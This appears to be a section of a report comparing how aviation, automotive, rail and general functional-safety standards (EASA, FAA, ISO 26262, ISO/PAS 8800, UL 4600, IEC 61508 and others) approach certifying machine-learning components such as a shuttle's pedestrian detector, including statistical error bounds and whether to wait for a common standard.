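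EASA's first proposal sets general requirements for all of aviation and covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. It includes guidance and ways of complying that EASA would accept. A second proposal is to attach the general requirements to the rules for particular fields. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had neither responded to the comments on the first proposal nor issued the second, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

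EASA has set limits similar to the committee's. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, the agency describes an initial cap on how critical an AI system may be and a ban on models learning during certified operations. Engineers may retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. Operators must also monitor models for performance drift. Bezzecchi and colleagues put the initial cap at level C, as in the joint draft.

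EASA calls the extra work "learning assurance". Applicants must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will generalise. One objective in EASA's earlier guidance is to provide measurable bounds on generalisation. People can agree on this aim and still disagree widely about what evidence would meet it.

After 30,000 tests without a mistake, the zero-failure bound puts the shuttle detector's failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, works for any number of observed failures:

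true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of tests, and δ is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. Both calculations are valid, but after 30,000 tests without a failure, this formula gives an upper limit of 0.7 per cent on the failure rate, about 70 times the other limit.

Theorists can also bound the error from the training data alone, by counting every model that training could have produced:

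true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million eight-bit parameters has H = 2^8,000,000 possible settings. With 100,000 training images, the square root comes to about 5.3, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate is no more than 530 percentage points above the training error. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but an applicant and an inspector could still agree on the purpose of the objective and disagree about whether a particular calculation meets it. EASA sponsored the MLEAP research project partly to find practical answers.

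They could also disagree about explanations. EASA expects developers and inspectors to be able to justify a model's behaviour, and users to understand its outputs well enough for their task. Where nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects applicants to add other protection. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's article, it considers any system unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot follow its inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, that would rule out the shuttle's detector whatever its test results.

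### The FAA starts with single projects

The FAA has so far written no general rules of this kind. Under its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the agency plans to work within existing certification processes, begin with low-criticality functions, and learn from each one. The first approvals will cover models that stay fixed once deployed. When an applicant proposes something new, the FAA and the applicant record an agreed method in an "issue paper" for that project.

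Collins Aerospace used this process for software that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, the conditions it was designed for and its training, along with its test results. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could satisfy the rules. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision.

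The Collins project shows that a regulator can accept a neural network without waiting for a new standard. It is a weak precedent for a pedestrian detector, because Collins already had an algorithm that produced recommendations. Its engineers could compare the network with that algorithm, as the designers of ACAS Xu could with their table. One of the three authors who describe the project works for Collins.

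The FAA doubts the joint draft for a reason that goes beyond timing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. A team could follow every step carefully and still produce a poor detector. The FAA would rather have applicants write requirements about six characteristics of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them:

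| Characteristic | What the applicant measures or shows |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the development data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its design domain |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use |
| Confidence | How good a given output is, as a number |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
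| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the valid inputs |

This list suits a component with a few numerical inputs. For a camera, no dataset can cover the valid inputs, and sensitivity to small pixel changes poorly predicts the effect of rain. Intended behaviour is also oddly defined as any output for an input inside the domain, and unintended behaviour as any output for an input outside it. If the domain includes dry afternoons, a detector that misses a wheelchair user on one would therefore be showing intended behaviour, and the miss would add only slightly to the expected error.

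The FAA's basic objection is still sound, but an inspector has to examine the development process to learn where the test data came from and whether the engineers had already used them for training. The shuttle's makers would need evidence about both the process and the finished model. Neither regulator has published a rule for deciding when strong evidence of one kind makes up for weak evidence of the other.

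### Road vehicles

Car makers have more published documents to work from than aircraft makers and face fewer prohibitions. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well people could avert it. These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The shuttle's makers might well assign ASIL D to failing to brake for a pedestrian, because the harm could be fatal, the shuttle meets pedestrians all day, and no driver is there to intervene.

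For each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), ISO 26262 recommends software development methods, such as measuring modified condition/decision coverage at ASIL D. Developers may use other methods if they justify them, so the standard does not forbid a neural network at ASIL D. However, it has no special provisions for learned components and does not explain how to get one accepted.

Two later documents fill part of this gap. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. It has no integrity levels and leaves the acceptance criterion to the manufacturer. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both earlier standards to AI. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, manage its data, choose protective measures, monitor the system in use, and write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS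 8800 sets no ceiling like aviation's level C. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers autonomous products as a whole. The first edition appeared in April 2020 and the third in 2023. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists many topics for the case to address, including machine learning. A developer may argue that a topic does not apply. The standard does not prescribe a design or set a minimum level of road safety, so two companies could both conform with very different safety targets.

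An aviation applicant who finds that a learned component needs level A knows that the joint draft provides no route to approval, and must redesign the system or negotiate with the regulator. The flexibility available to the shuttle's makers means they can always write an argument, but a weak one may be accepted, depending on the assessor and on whether the authorities where the shuttle runs require an assessment at all.

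### General functional safety and rail

Many industrial safety standards derive from IEC 61508. A table of software techniques in its 2010 edition lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 or above. The entry covers only that use, and "not recommended" means that a developer who uses the technique anyway must justify the choice. It is therefore not a ban on machine learning, though people sometimes cite it as one.

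ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, offers guidance without setting requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assure Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are sufficient only with additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods is adequate. The report also classifies the technology by its use, which ranges from making decisions within a safety function to having no effect on safety.

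A small network that engineers can check against a complete table arguably belongs in Class I. The pedestrian detector is not in Class I, but engineers could disagree about whether it belongs in Class II or Class III, because that depends on whether the available methods are sufficient. They can use the classification to state their disagreement more clearly, but it does not resolve it. ISO and IEC began the TS 22440 series to turn this guidance into requirements, with further guidance and worked examples.

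For railways, *Railway Applications* (2026) proposes a smaller change. This draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, mainly adds clarifications and guidance on AI and machine learning. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, circulated it for comment in April 2026 and has scheduled publication for April 2027.

### Five questions compared

The table compares the documents that set requirements, together with the FAA's practice. "Applicant" means the company seeking approval.

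| Document or practice | Allowed at the highest integrity levels? | May the model learn in service? | Prescribed steps or argument? | Where is the domain defined? | Who sets numerical targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | No, level C at most | No | Set objectives, more of them for severe failures | ML constituent, under system requirements | Regulator for the aircraft, applicant for the model |
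| EASA's 2025 proposal | Not at first | No | Specifications, with accepted ways to comply | System and ML constituent | Regulator for the aircraft, applicant for the model |
| FAA, project by project | Starts at low levels | Not in the first approvals | A method agreed for each project | Learned function | Regulator for the aircraft, applicant for the model |
| ISO 26262 | No specific rule | No specific rule | Recommended methods and a safety case | Driving situations for a vehicle function | The standard for random hardware failures, nobody for software |
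| ISO 21448 | Has no integrity levels | No specific rule | Argument from analysis and tests | Vehicle function | Manufacturer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, with an adequate argument | Changes need renewed assurance | Argument | Vehicle, then AI system | Manufacturer |
| UL 4600 | Yes, with an adequate argument | Not ruled out | Safety case | Whole vehicle | Manufacturer |
| IEC 61508 | Discourages one use of AI from SIL 2 | No specific rule | Recommended methods, with justified alternatives | Safety function | The standard, for each SIL |

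The aviation documents come closest to agreeing about learning in service, which, like retraining, would weaken earlier test results. The joint committee postponed the subject from the beginning, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) defers "online" learning until after the standard is published. In the meantime, a production system may collect data, but engineers must retrain the model separately and release the result as a new version.

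The documents differ most over the highest integrity levels, partly because of the vehicles and partly because of how they are regulated. A shuttle can usually stop within a few metres and wait for help, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. An aircraft also cannot enter service until an authority has approved its design, so the authority needs to know in advance what it will accept. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards, as it has with Waymo.

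The column on numerical targets does not show how to turn a target into a detection rate or an amount of test data. An aviation regulator can require that a failure occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, but it has no table for making this conversion. The applicant has to work it out, as Pai did for the runway signs, and each assumption can change the answer by a large factor. Car makers have to do the same calculation, but they may also choose the target it starts from.

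EASA also leaves work to the applicant by defining separate domains for the system and the ML constituent. Werner and colleagues find that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the system into the evidence needed for the ML constituent.

### Whether to wait for consensus

DO-178C is the best precedent for waiting. An international committee wrote it, and both the FAA and EASA accept it, so a manufacturer can develop software once for both markets. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the same for machine learning. They warn that separate approvals would duplicate so much work that manufacturers might abandon the technology, including uses that could improve safety, such as detecting obstacles near a helicopter. Their employers would benefit from a single process, but duplicated certification would cost money regardless of that interest.

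Waiting also reduces the risk of standardising a bad measure. In 2017, neuron coverage looked like a natural successor to structural coverage. If a committee had required it in 2018, manufacturers would now be spending money to reach a score that a few random images can produce, and inspectors would be accepting that score as evidence. Once a measure is in a standard, companies build tools and contracts around it, and removing it can take years.

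Companies keep building products while standards committees deliberate. Waymo's cars were driving in 15 cities when the aviation committee was still revising its draft. Without a common standard, companies and regulators decide in private what evidence is enough, and outsiders learn little about what they decided. Interim rules can at least make the requirements public. They can also be strict where little is known, as the cap at level C is, and be relaxed as evidence accumulates.

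Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, the FAA and EASA could review the same pilot projects together, accept each other's findings under their existing safety agreement, and publish their expectations for common uses. Joint reviews seem the most promising, because two inspectors looking at the same evidence would find out exactly where they disagree, which the agencies' published principles are too general to show.

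Supporters of sector-by-sector standards point out that what counts as acceptable evidence depends on the consequences of failure. An hour of testing costs far more in the air than on a town street. A tumour missed on one scan may be found on the next, but a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian has no comparable chance to correct the error. Each sector also has its own regulators, accident records and ways to reach a safe state, so a standard written for all of them might contain little beyond advice to collect good data. EASA made a related point in September 2026, when it offered its approach to Asian and Pacific authorities as a source of common questions and terms, without suggesting that they copy one regulatory model unchanged.

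Separate standards are harder to justify where sectors face the same technical problem. Successive video frames are correlated whether the camera is on a train or a tractor, and retraining can invalidate earlier test results in both cases. Committees that solve these problems separately will waste effort, and some will get them wrong. It would be sensible for sectors to share definitions and statistical methods but set their own thresholds. TR 5469 and the TS 22440 series could supply much of the shared material if sector committees use them.

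The National Academies committee's 2025 report sets out a research agenda rather than a standard for regulators to adopt. The committee wants machine-learning researchers, who have mostly pursued average performance, to work much more closely with safety engineers, who worry about rare failures. Its priorities include engineering data for safety, training models with safety in mind, handling unfamiliar inputs, and developing better methods of testing and evaluation.

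The agenda is consistent with the aviation committee's caution, because a standard cannot yet require methods at level A if researchers still need to develop them. The agenda is less useful to an inspector who must decide on an application this year, and research alone will not settle how much risk the public should accept.

Standards committees lack a coverage measure that predicts failures in service. Such a measure would help them far more than another way to highlight the pixels behind a decision, which would change little. To validate one, researchers would have to score many detectors before release, follow them through millions of encounters, and check whether those with higher scores failed less often. Manufacturers hold most of the data needed for such a study, and a regulator could make sharing it a condition of approval.
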